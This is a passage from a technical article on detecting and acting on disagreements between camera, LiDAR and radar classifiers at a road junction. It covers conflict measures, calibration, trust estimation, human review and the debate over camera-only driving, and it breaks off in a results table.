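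The measure comes from *query by committee*, a method for choosing which examples a person should label next. Several models vote on each unlabelled example, and the person labels those that split the vote most. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the usual reasoning, which is that such examples are ambiguous or poorly covered by the training data. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) reports evidence that vote entropy also indicates errors. For a program that tags words in text, the average normalized vote entropy was 0.25 on correctly tagged words and 0.66 on wrongly tagged ones. The gap is encouraging, but the averages don't show how many wrongly tagged words scored close to 0, and a monitor would miss those.

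Services that return a probability for each class allow a finer comparison. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) describes two scores of this kind. *Consensus entropy*, which it traces to Dagan and Engelson in 1995, averages the sources' probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. The other score, from McCallum and Nigam in 1998, measures how far each source's probabilities are from that average. If the sources have equal weight, it is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. For two sources with probabilities p and q, and their average m, it equals

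½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

Suppose the camera gives truck a probability of 0.9 and car 0.1, while the LiDAR gives truck 0.2 and car 0.8. The averages are 0.55 for truck and 0.45 for car. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from these averages is 0.42 bits for the camera and 0.37 bits for the LiDAR. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of those two values, 0.40 bits. It would be 0 if the two outputs were identical and 1 if each source assigned probability 1 to a different class.

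Consensus entropy, the entropy of the sources' averaged prediction, is a poor choice for a monitor because it doesn't separate uncertainty within each source from disagreement between them. If the camera and the LiDAR each give 0.5 to truck and 0.5 to car, their average is the same as when the camera is certain of a truck and the LiDAR is certain of a car. Consensus entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 in the first and 1 bit in the second.

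A single odd source can dominate the divergence. *Active Learning by Query by Committee with Robust Divergences* (2022) warns that some committee members may well behave as outliers, especially if each member trains on a random resample of the data. Such outliers are a nuisance when choosing examples to label, but detecting them is closer to a monitor's purpose, since a source that suddenly differs from all the others may be broken.

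### Conflict mass

Dempster-Shafer theory combines evidence from sources that can leave part of their judgement open. Each source spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of classes. The radar can put weight on "truck", on "truck or bus", or, to the extent that it is undecided, on all five classes together. *Conflict mass*, K, is the total weight that two sources put on incompatible answers. We calculate it by multiplying each weight from one source by each weight from the other, then adding the products for pairs of answers with no class in common.

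Suppose the camera gives truck 0.7, car 0.2 and undecided 0.1, and the radar gives truck 0.1, car 0.6 and undecided 0.3. The camera's "truck" contradicts the radar's "car", and the camera's "car" contradicts the radar's "truck", so

K = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.44.

Weight on "undecided" doesn't add to K, which is useful when a sensor provides no usable data. Suppose rain blocks the LiDAR while the camera service puts all its weight on "truck". If the LiDAR service spreads its probability evenly over the five classes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.61, even though there is no LiDAR evidence against a truck. If the LiDAR service puts all its weight on "undecided" instead, K is 0.

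Most classifiers assign no weight to "undecided", so the operator has to add it. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (Martin, 2017) describes *discounting*, which multiplies a source's weights by a reliability between 0 and 1 and moves the remainder to "undecided". With a reliability of 0.8 for the radar, K in the example falls from 0.44 to 0.35. The operator can estimate the reliability by testing the radar service on labelled data.

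K can be high even when two sources agree completely, which is a known flaw. If both give 0.5 to truck and 0.5 to car, K is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, although their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0. When all the weight is on single classes, K is the chance that two labels drawn at random, one from each output, would differ, so it is high whenever the sources are unsure. Martin argues for this reason that K does not measure conflict between sources.

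The table compares the scores for two sources that consider only "truck" and "car". K is almost the same in the middle three rows, although the labels differ in one, match in another and are tied in the third.

| Camera's probability of truck | LiDAR's probability of truck | Labels | Jensen-Shannon divergence | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Differ | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | Differ | 0.0003 | 0.50 |
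| 0.95 | 0.51 | Match | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Tied | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Match | 0 | 0.10 |

A monitor that used only the divergence would also miss some errors. In the second row the labels differ, so at least one must be wrong, yet the divergence is almost 0. It makes sense to record whether the labels match as well, and to use labelled data to test how much each measure helps detect errors.

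Lefèvre, Elouedi and Mercier (2011), in *Towards an alarm for opposition conflict in a conjunctive combination*, want to use K as an alarm but show why it often can't serve as one. In their example, two sources with nearly the same weights (0.60 and 0.59 on one class, 0.30 and 0.31 on another) have a K of 0.363. Swapping the second source's two weights makes the sources favor different classes, but raises K only to 0.447.

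K also grows as sources are added, even if they all agree. If each source splits its weight evenly between two classes, K is 0.5 with two sources, 0.75 with three and 0.94 with five. In simulations by Lefèvre and colleagues with more than 20 sources, K was so close to 1 that it no longer showed whether one source contradicted the rest. An operator who adds a source therefore can't keep the old threshold on K.

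Their remedy amounts to multiplying K by a distance between the sources' outputs. With one such distance, the two cases above score 0.004 and 0.13, so the real disagreement scores about 30 times higher. The distance alone is not enough, because it is also large between a confident source and an undecided one. Martin proposes a related measure that is zero whenever one answer is a vaguer version of the other, such as "truck or bus" and "truck".

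### Zadeh's example and the replies to it

*Dempster's rule*, the theory's standard way of merging two sources, discards the contradictory products and divides the others by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again. For the camera and radar above, it gives truck 0.52, car 0.43 and undecided 0.05. These figures look like ordinary doubt about one object and don't show that 44% of the combined weight was contradictory.

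Lotfi Zadeh's example shows how badly the rule can fail. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for the theory, describes two doctors who examine the same patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis, the other assigns 0.99 to concussion, and both assign the remaining 0.01 to a brain tumour. Their diagnoses overlap only on the tumour, where the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. K is therefore 0.9999, and dividing by 1 − K turns the 0.0001 into 1. The combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

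The same result could occur at the junction. If the camera assigns 0.99 to truck and 0.01 to bus, and the LiDAR assigns 0.99 to car and 0.01 to bus, the merged answer is "bus" with complete certainty. Checking only the merged score would miss the conflict, so the monitor has to read K before the system merges the sources.

Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the problem lies in how the example models the doctors, not in the rule. A weight of exactly zero means that a doctor has ruled a disease out. If both doctors are reliable and each has ruled out the other's diagnosis, only the tumour is left. The guide agrees with Haenni and reworks the example so that each doctor judges only the two diseases they considered, and either doctor could be right. The result gives 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" without dividing it between the two. *DSmT*, which presents a rival theory, objects that Haenni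 solved a modified example and left Zadeh's original unsolved.

The false certainty depends on the zeros, which supports Haenni. If the camera and the LiDAR each move 0.01 from their preferred class to "undecided", Dempster's rule gives 0.49 to truck, 0.49 to car and only about 0.015 to bus. But K is still 0.98, and the merged answer still doesn't show this conflict.

Other researchers blame the rule and move the conflicting weight elsewhere. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several replacements on a version of the example with 0.9 and 0.1, where K is 0.99. Smets's rule leaves the 0.99 as explicit conflict. Yager's rule moves it to "undecided". Dubois and Prade's rule gives 0.81 to "meningitis or concussion" and divides most of the rest between the two pairs that include the tumour. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025)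 offers another method and tests it on a similar, highly conflicting example. For a monitor, Smets's rule is the most useful of these because it keeps the conflict visible. Lefèvre and colleagues point out that redistributing the conflict can lose information about a possible malfunction.

In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the dispute with an electronic circuit. One sub-circuit sent current through three lamps in the proportions 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and a second used the proportions 0, 0.9 and 0.1. With both switched on, the shares were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and Dezert et al. conclude that nature contradicts Dempster's rule. This is weak evidence because currents through a shared lamp add up, so the circuit was bound to match simple averaging. The experiment doesn't show that evidence should combine in the same way.

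Their other example is more troubling for anyone who monitors a merged answer, because the disagreement leaves no trace in it. Suppose the camera gives "truck" 0.6 and "truck or bus" 0.4, while the LiDAR gives "car" 0.7, "truck or bus" 0.2 and undecided 0.1. The conflict K is 0.7, but Dempster's rule returns exactly the camera's original weights, as it would at any level of conflict below 1.

Defenders of Dempster's rule often say that users should check the level of conflict before they trust the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* calls this trivially true but objects that no theory specifies beforehand which level is acceptable. The objection is fair as a point about theory, but an operator can set a limit using labelled data and the consequences of errors.

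### Conflict on a mobile robot

Carlson and Murphy tested whether conflict can reveal a wrong map when no correct map is available. They drove a robot with sonar and a laser down three hallways. The robot divided the floor into cells about 10 centimetres wide and gave each cell weights for "occupied" and "empty". A cell can't be both, so a reading that contradicts earlier ones produces conflict. They built separate maps from the sonar and the laser, so the conflict came from successive readings of one sensor, not from comparing the two. Fifteen runs gave 30 series of maps, and they measured the errors against hand-made maps of the hallways.

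They compared 11 indicators of inconsistency at various thresholds, 355 combinations in all. The *Gambino indicator*, named after the lead author of a 1997 paper, did best overall. It counts how many times a single reading raises the conflict mass by at least 10% in a cell that is already at least 50% "occupied" or "empty". It therefore detects abrupt contradictions of settled cells but not a slow build-up of small conflicts.

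At a threshold of 2, the indicator flagged none of the accurate maps and missed 7% of the inaccurate ones. Its average score over a map had a correlation of 0.77 with the map's total error. The sum of all the conflict had a correlation of about −0.47, so maps with more conflict tended to have fewer errors. In earlier work with sonar alone, however, the same sum had a correlation of 0.92 with map error. One scale evidently didn't suit both sensors. The junction's operator should expect a similar problem and set a separate threshold for each pair of sources.

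The results for the Gambino indicator are probably optimistic. Carlson and Murphy chose its threshold using the same runs that they report, all in three uncluttered hallways. The correlation of 0.77 is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the 355 combinations they tried. Another indicator, which looks for connected areas of high conflict, had a lower correlation of 0.68 that remains significant after the correction.

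They also warn that any such method can fail if its sources give wrong information under the same conditions. They think this rarely happens for a robot with a few sensors and fast-changing surroundings, and expect more trouble in applications that consult many similar sources, such as websites. The problem seems more likely at a road junction than on a moving robot, because the junction's sensors keep the same view and may be in the same fog for hours.

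### Giving less weight to the outlier

Services also report numbers, such as an object's length. In *Multi-Sensor Conflict Measurement and Information Fusion*, Wei, Ball and Anderson (2018) turn each sensor's recent readings into an interval, the mean plus or minus three standard deviations, and score how little the intervals overlap. The score is the share of sensors whose interval excludes a given value, averaged over all values from the lowest endpoint to the highest. If the camera's interval for a truck's length is 7 to 9 metres and the LiDAR's is 8 to 10, the score is 0.33. If the radar's interval is 3 to 5 metres, the score for the radar and camera is 0.67.

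Their fusion method then gives each sensor less weight the more it conflicts with the others. They tested it on four streams of positions from stereo cameras, one of which was a copy of another with artificial noise added. When the noise was a constant offset, the average error in the affected coordinate was 4.5, compared with 25.0 for a plain average. When the noise was a few isolated spikes, the error was only slightly lower than for a plain average, at 0.54 compared with 0.65.

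This set-up suits the method, because three clean streams always outnumbered the noisy one, and one of the clean streams served as the correct answer. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the majority is right and that their measure can't detect when the outlier is the correct sensor. If the camera and the LiDAR share an error, as in the earlier example, their method would give less weight to the radar that contradicts them.

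Methods that push sources toward a consensus can also inflate confidence. In *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs*, Masakuna, Utete and Kroon (2020) repeatedly adjust each classifier's probabilities until all the classifiers agree, giving more weight to classifiers with similar answers. In one example, two classifiers initially give a class probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, but after seven rounds both give it more than 0.999. The method was usually more accurate than voting or averaging on their test datasets, but Masakuna and colleagues caution that its outputs are not calibrated probabilities. A monitor should calculate its disagreement score from the original probabilities, which are 0.3 and 0.8 in this example.

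### A threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a review. Suppose reviewing one object counts as a loss of 1 and missing an error counts as a loss of 20, in whatever unit the operator prefers. If the label has a probability p of being wrong, leaving it alone loses 20p on average, so a review is worthwhile when 20p exceeds 1, which means p is above 5%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a review divided by the loss from a missed error.

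This assumes that a review always finds the error. A review that finds only 80% of errors saves 16p on average, which raises the threshold to 6.25%. The loss from an error can also vary by class. If confusing a truck with a bus has a loss of only 2, the threshold is 50%. Labelling a pedestrian as a car may have a loss of 200, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%. Using one threshold for all contradictions would send too many trucks to review and too few pedestrians.

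If missed errors are harmful enough, even labels on which the camera and LiDAR agree need review. When the LiDAR repeated 40% of the camera's errors, about 2.1% of agreed labels were wrong, which is below the 5% threshold, so the system can accept them. If a missed error were 100 times as bad as a review, the threshold would be 1%, and every agreed label would need a review. The monitor would then save no work, and the operator would need a better source.

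### Calibrating the score

The cost rule requires a probability of error, and none of the scores is one. A divergence of 0.4, for example, doesn't mean a 40% chance that the camera is wrong. A high AUROC shows only that a score tends to rank errors above correct answers, not that the score is a probability. The operator has to *calibrate* the score by measuring, on objects whose true class is known, how often the classification is wrong at each score level.

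Suppose the operator labels a random sample of 2,000 objects from the junction and sorts them by the divergence between the camera and the LiDAR.

| Divergence | Objects | Wrong camera labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,700 | 17 | 1% |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| Above 0.5 | 80 | 56 | 70% |

With a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 20, the 5% rule sets the threshold at a divergence of 0.2, which results in 150 reviews and 23 missed errors, for a total cost of 610. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would double the reviews to 300 but find only 6 more errors, raising the total cost to 640. Reviewing either nothing or everything would cost 2,000. The 17 errors in the top row are not worth finding at these costs, because finding them would take 1,700 reviews and avoid only 340 in error costs.

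The error rate in the second row is uncertain. With 6 errors in 150 objects, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.5% to 8.5%, so the true rate may be above or below 5%. The operator can label more objects in that row's range before deciding, but a wrong choice would do little harm because the two thresholds differ by only 30 in total cost.

A calibration applies only to conditions like those of its sample. Suppose fog raises the camera's error rate from 5% to 15% but doesn't change the distribution of scores among wrong labels or among correct ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of error in the second row rises from 4% to about 12%, and those objects now need a review. In practice, fog probably changes the scores too, so the operator should calibrate separately for fog. The operator should also calibrate separately for classes and distances whose normal rates of disagreement differ widely.

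### Requiring several frames

An object takes many frames to cross the junction, and the monitor can compare the sources in each one. Suppose it makes 10 comparisons per second, an object stays in view for 4 seconds, and each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the frames were independent, 33% of correctly labelled objects would trigger at least one false alarm in their 40 comparisons. If an alarm required disagreement in three consecutive frames, about 0.004% would.

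Successive frames aren't independent, however, because a glare spot, a half-hidden wheel or a bad pairing usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second. Suppose a false alarm in one frame has a 90% chance of continuing in the next, with the overall rate still at 1%. About 5% of objects would then trigger an alarm in at least one frame, and just under 4% would do so in three frames in a row. Requiring three consecutive frames would therefore remove about a fifth of the false alarms instead of nearly all of them.

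Requiring a contradiction to last more than one frame can still be worthwhile, because it filters out brief glitches such as a single bad pairing. However, it delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds after the first frame, and a vehicle at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time. The monitor may also miss an object that appears only briefly, such as a cyclist passing between two lorries. For contradictions that involve pedestrians or cyclists, the operator might accept more false alarms and act on a single frame.

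Agreement over many frames is no better as evidence. If both services label a truck "bus" because of its tarpaulin, they may repeat the mistake in all 40 frames. If the correlation between errors is 0.9 for neighbouring frames and falls steadily as the frames get further apart, averaging 40 frames reduces the random error about as much as averaging three independent frames would. Carlson and Murphy corrected for this kind of dependence when they tested the significance of their correlations, because each map in a series included the readings used for the previous one.

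A frame adds more evidence when the view has changed. The operator could count a new vote only after the object has moved several metres or turned, so that the sensors capture another side. Each object should also count only once in calibration. Forty labelled frames of one truck would make the sample look large but mostly show how the services respond to that truck.

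## Finding which source is wrong and acting on an alarm

When the camera labels an object a truck and the LiDAR labels it a car, the alarm gives little indication of which source is wrong. The system still has to choose a label and decide how to act in the meantime. Deciding how to act is sometimes easier, because an approaching vehicle may be able to slow down safely without knowing whether the object is a truck or a car.

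### Plain and weighted votes

A majority vote is the simplest way to identify the wrong source, but two sources that share an error will outvote a correct one, as happened to the radar in the earlier example.

A weighted vote gives more influence to sources that have been accurate in similar conditions. Suppose labelled tests at the junction show that at night the camera mislabels 20% of objects, the radar 25% and the LiDAR 4%, with wrong labels spread evenly over the four wrong classes. The camera labels a real truck "truck" with probability 0.8 and a real car "truck" with probability 0.2/4 = 0.05. Its "truck" label is therefore 0.8/0.05 = 16 times as likely for a truck as for a car. By the same calculation, a "truck" label from the radar is 12 times as likely for a truck as for a car, and a "car" label from the LiDAR is 96 times as likely for a car as for a truck.

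If trucks and cars are equally common, and the camera reports a truck while the LiDAR reports a car, a car is 96/16 = 6 times as likely as a truck. A system that used daytime error rates of 5% for both sensors would treat this conflict as a tie. If the radar also reports a truck and its errors are independent, the combined factor for a truck rises from 16 to 192, which makes a truck 192/96 = 2 times as likely as a car. But if the radar service copied its label from the camera, that label adds no evidence, and the same three labels still make a car 6 times as likely.

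Liu and colleagues weight each source by multiplying five factors: how well that type of sensor measures the attribute in question, how reliable the source has been, how confident its current detection is, how uncertain the measurement is, and how well the measurement fits the current estimate. If no class gets enough weight, the system marks the label as ambiguous.

On nuScenes scenes, this method resolved 91.7% of conflicts, while the comparison methods resolved less than 5%. The gap overstates the method's advantage, because the comparison methods either pooled all the detections or left a language model to sort them out. The score may also be a poor measure of how well the method resolves conflicts over class, since the matching rule appears to link a report to a real object only if their classes agree.

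The reliability factor has a weakness that any similar system could share. Liu and colleagues update it with

r_new = βr_old + (1 − β)s,

where s is 1 if the source's report fits the current estimate, 0.5 if it is suspicious and 0 if the system rejects it. (This β is a smoothing constant, unrelated to the β for common causes.) The score measures fit with the other sources, not with the truth. With β = 0.9 and ten comparisons per second, a radar that correctly contradicted a shared error would lose about 65% of its reliability score in one second. A safer method is to update reliability only from objects whose class someone has confirmed.

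### Trust built up over time

A longer record of agreement can help identify a source that is repeatedly wrong. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, study a network of drones that track objects on the ground with cameras and share the objects' positions. The paper uses a hidden Markov model to estimate how trustworthy each drone and each reported object is, which can change over time and can't be observed directly.

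Each drone first carries its previous trust estimates forward. It then predicts what a neighbour should have seen, given the neighbour's position and field of view, and compares this with what the neighbour reported. The comparison gives a value v between 0 and 1, where 1 means full consistency, and a confidence c. Two running totals record the evidence for and against trust:

α increases by c × v, and β increases by ω × c × (1 − v).

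The expected trust is α/(α + β). Setting ω above 1 for poor matches makes trust quicker to lose than to gain.

Suppose we apply this to the junction's camera, starting with α = β = 1 and counting every comparison with full confidence. After 18 consistent comparisons and 2 contradictions, the expected trust is 0.86 with ω = 1 and 0.73 with ω = 3. After five more contradictions, it is 0.70 with ω = 1 and 0.46 with ω = 3. The heavier penalty lowers trust in a broken camera faster, but it does the same to a working camera if the other sources are wrong.

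Hallyburton and Pajic tested the method in the CARLA simulator with 25 drones, some of which began reporting objects that didn't exist. Precision, the share of reported objects that were real, fell at first with or without trust estimation. With trust estimation, it recovered to about its earlier level once the system had identified the faulty drones and reduced their influence. Trust estimates became more accurate as the number of drones rose from 10 to 50, and less accurate as more drones were compromised.

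The method depends on overlapping views. If only one drone can see a piece of ground, data from the other drones can't reveal a false object there. Wrong starting estimates of trust also make faults harder to detect, particularly when there are few drones. The junction's sensors overlap much more, but there are only three, so if two sources share an error, their agreement could keep their trust scores high while lowering the third's. A single trust score per source would also hide differences in a camera's performance, such as being good with trucks and poor with cyclists at night.

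### A later look or another sensor

Some conflicts disappear as the object gets closer or turns, so a system can wait if it doesn't have to act yet. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second toward a disputed obstacle 60 metres away. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres to stop, so it can wait about 1.3 seconds before braking. The monitor gets 13 more comparisons in that time, but they will add little if the view hardly changes. If fog hides the obstacle until it is 30 metres away, the vehicle has no time to wait.

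Another sensor helps most if it measures something that differs between the two possible answers. If the choice is between a truck and a car, a second LiDAR across the road could measure the side that the first one cannot see. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest sending highly trusted drones to inspect objects or other drones whose trustworthiness is unknown. Sensors at a junction are fixed in place, but a steerable camera could turn towards the object.

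### Sending disagreements to a person

A human reviewer can also look at the scene directly and choose an answer that neither source gave. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues tested human review of disagreements in image classification and driving. A primary system makes the decisions, and a separately trained second system does the same task. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the case goes to a person. The method needs only the outputs, so it works even if nobody can inspect the primary system.

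The image experiment used the networks ResNet-50 as the primary system and VGG-16 as the second. Both classified the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. They chose different labels for 11,645 images, or 23.3%. Fridman and colleagues did not have people review these images, but assumed that a person would label all of them correctly.

The table shows the results. An answer is a top-1 error if its highest-scoring class is wrong, and a top-5 error if the true class is not among its five highest-scoring classes.

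| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| The two networks combined | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-50, with 23.3% of images sent to a person at random | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50, with all disagreements sent to a person | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Reviewing the disagreements reduced top-1 error far more than reviewing the same number of random images. ResNet-50 had misclassified about 62% of the images sent for review. The remaining 10.7% error comes entirely from images that both networks gave the same wrong label.

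Both networks were wrong, with different labels, on about 9.5% of the images, or 41% of the disagreements. Given these figures, a rule that always picked the correct network when there was one would still have a top-1 error of about 20.2%. Much of the advantage of human review in this experiment therefore comes from the reviewer being able to reject both answers.

Fridman and colleagues were surprised that two networks trained on the same data failed so differently. Even so, both networks were wrong on about 20.2% of images, far more than the 7.3% expected if their errors were independent. Assuming a perfect reviewer is also generous for a task with 1,000 classes. A reviewer who got 10% of the disputed images wrong would raise the final top-1 error from 10.7% to 13.0%.

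### The driving experiment

The driving experiment used the first version of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, as the primary system. The second system was a neural network that chose a steering angle from forward-facing video. Fridman and colleagues trained it on a balanced sample from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 cars. They capped both systems' steering angles at 10 degrees in either direction and added up the differences between them over one second. The best threshold for this sum was equivalent to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees.

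There was no record of when Autopilot's steering was wrong, so the monitor was used to try to predict *disengagements*, when the driver took back control or Autopilot handed it over. The data contained 6,500 disengagements. The test drew equally from periods around disengagements and periods of ordinary driving, and the monitor classified 90.4% of the samples correctly.

On the road, however, ordinary driving is much more common than disengagement. Fridman and colleagues counted the five seconds before each disengagement and the second after it, about 2.6% of the 420 hours in total. They do not report how much of the driving the monitor would flag. If its error rate were 9.6% both near disengagements and in ordinary driving, it would flag about 12% of driving time, or seven minutes in every hour, and only about one flagged second in five would be near a disengagement.

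Disengagement is also a rough measure of difficulty, since a driver may take over just to leave the highway. Because both systems steer from forward-facing cameras, low sun could cause errors in both. Fridman and colleagues installed the monitor in a Tesla Model S, where it displayed a warning less than 200 milliseconds after the camera recorded the image. They report that it seemed to work reliably during an evening rush hour, but give no error rates for that drive.

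### Alarm fatigue and deference

Frequent false alarms can make people stop responding, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If one warning in five is useful, a driver who responds to one in five without being able to tell which are useful will ignore about 80% of the useful ones.

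Reviewers who do respond may defer to the machine. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were about 82% and 46%. A reviewer who sees two conflicting labels may be less inclined to defer, because there is no single suggestion to accept, but the researchers didn't test that.

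The junction's operator can reduce both problems. At 30 seconds each, the 969 alarms from two independent sources would take a reviewer about eight hours, so the operator should send only the conflicts that justify the reviewer's time. The reviewer should see the original recordings first, without the services' labels or scores, and should be able to answer "neither" or "can't tell". Mixing in some objects whose class is already known would show how often the reviewer makes mistakes.

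### Acting before the conflict is settled

Human review takes seconds at best, so a vehicle approaching the object usually has to respond before the review is finished. One option is to plan for both hypotheses. If one source reports a pedestrian and another a cyclist, the object might move 3 metres in the next two seconds at walking speed or 10 metres at cycling speed. The vehicle can avoid the area the object could reach in either case until the object's motion rules out one hypothesis. This works for one or two objects, but in heavy traffic it may leave the vehicle with nowhere to go.

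The system can also avoid choosing between the reported classes. If the sources report "truck" and "car", it can use the broader label "vehicle", which is correct unless both sources are badly wrong. If they report "pedestrian" and "car", it can record an unidentified object with a position and size, which is enough to avoid hitting it. But a service that predicts the object's motion will have less information to use, because pedestrians and cars move so differently.

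Which label is more cautious depends, like the alarm threshold, on how bad each kind of error is. If mistaking a pedestrian for a car is 200 times as bad as the reverse, "pedestrian" is the better label even when its probability is only 1%. But if the city also uses labels chosen this way to count traffic, it will count too many pedestrians, so the system should store the original answers separately.

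Slowing down leaves more time to resolve the conflict between the sources. In the example of the obstacle 60 metres away, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second instead of 20 needs only about 8 metres to stop, so it can wait about 5.2 seconds before braking instead of 1.3. Stopping removes the time pressure, but a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision, and stopping too often blocks traffic.

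### A test car that stopped for a poster

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these responses in a design for automated vehicles. Several AI models run side by side, each producing its own list of objects. A "function monitor" compares the lists, but only within a "safe zone" around the vehicle. The zone's size depends on the vehicle's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. This avoids alarms about distant objects that don't yet affect the vehicle.

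The monitor compares the class, distance and size of objects inside the zone. If the differences exceed limits taken from a hazard analysis, it raises a safety flag and records the sensor data. The full design then uses a majority vote to exclude the inconsistent model from fusion.

A separate "anomaly monitor" checks whether the scene resembles the models' training data. If it doesn't, the vehicle is supposed to switch to a simpler, non-AI system that groups LiDAR points and fits basic shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If the vehicle can't resolve a problem itself, a remote operator can change its driving mode, stop it, drive it or send someone to help.

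Aslam and colleagues tested the function monitor in a car park in Germany, using a Volkswagen ID.3 with one camera model and one LiDAR model. They placed a box with a poster of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the LiDAR model detected a few points but assigned no vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor flagged the conflict and the vehicle made an emergency stop.

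With only two models, a majority vote couldn't identify which was wrong. Stopping was reasonable because there was a real box in the road, even though it wasn't a truck. The test doesn't show that the vehicle stopped only because of the monitor, since a system that relied on the camera would probably have braked too. A system that relied only on the LiDAR model's classified objects might have hit the box.

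Aslam and colleagues tested the two monitors separately and qualitatively, and they report no rate of missed conflicts or unnecessary stops. They have not yet tested the switch to the simpler system. They plan quantitative tests on public roads.

### Saving the scene for retraining

In Aslam and colleagues' other test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, the car stopped, and the system saved the recording. After the team retrained the model on the recording, the model recognized the person in the same staged scene as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm. The result doesn't show whether the model would recognize another person lying on a different road.

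Saving only flagged scenes makes recording manageable, since the project's test vehicles produce about 33 gigabytes of data per kilometre. Fridman and colleagues likewise propose using disagreements to find difficult cases for training. But a training set built this way contains no silent errors, so the operator should also save a random sample of objects on which the sources agree.

Someone also needs to label the saved scenes independently. If the system uses the majority's answer as the training label, a correct minority source will learn the majority's mistake. The sources will then disagree less often, but the monitor will miss more errors. Retraining every service on the same corrected scenes could also make their remaining errors more alike, so the operator should measure their shared errors again.

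### Whether extra sensors make a vehicle less safe

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that a vehicle is safer without sensors that can contradict its cameras. In an August 2025 post quoted by Teslarati, he called the problem "sensor contention" and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He was replying to Uber's chief executive, who had said that all of Uber's self-driving partners combine cameras, radar and LiDAR and that he thought this was the right approach.

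Musk had made a similar argument in April 2021, when he said that vision was much more precise than radar and that Tesla should concentrate on it instead of combining the two. The next month, Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar. It kept radar in the Model S and Model X for the time being, according to GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot*. Drive Tesla Canada reported that a software update later that year turned off the radar in about 1,000 cars.

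Radar chips were also scarce in 2021, so two Chinese carmakers delivered cars first and installed their radar later. 42HOW (2021) considered whether the shortage explained Tesla's decision but concluded it didn't fit the technical reasons given by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI. Electrek (2025) says Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep the radar.

The problem Musk raises is real. A radar that measures height poorly can mistake an overpass for an obstacle, and the car may then brake unnecessarily. But removing the radar leaves the camera's errors uncorrected and eliminates the contradictions that could reveal them.

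Whether a second sensor makes the vehicle safer therefore depends partly on what the vehicle does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a vehicle has two equally accurate, independent sources and stops whenever they disagree. As calculated earlier, the camera is wrong in about half of these cases. Stopping is then better than trusting the camera alone if an unnecessary stop does less harm than an undetected camera error. If an unnecessary stop does much more harm, Musk's conclusion holds for a vehicle that stops, but one that only slows down or waits for another reading could still benefit from the second sensor.

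Waymo operates driverless taxis with cameras, LiDAR and radar. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says the sensors do more than check one another and are "not backups to each other", according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He argues that a system with weak sensing improves quickly at first but levels off before it is safe enough to drive without a human driver. Motional, another robotaxi developer, also uses several types of sensor.

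Dolgov gave two examples of sensors compensating for one another. Motorpage's *Waymo усомнилась в подходе Tesla* reports that LiDAR detected a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm when the cameras had almost no visibility. TechRadar's *Waymos VD säger att självkörande system med enbart kameror inte räcker* reports that another car returned safely to its depot after a branch caught in a wiper and blocked a camera. He accepts that cameras alone might roughly match a human driver. His examples show how extra sensors can help, but they come from a company defending its own design and don't show how often conflicts cause harm.

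Crash rates don't settle the dispute either. TechRadar repeats Electrek's claim that Tesla's own figures show three times as many crashes as human drivers have, even with a safety monitor in the car. But Tesla and Waymo also differ in software, routes and supervision, so comparing their crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors.

Liu and colleagues' results provide a more direct, though imperfect, comparison. The table gives mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, on two driving datasets.

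| Method | nuScenes | Waymo Open Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR alone | 60.3 | 68.4 |
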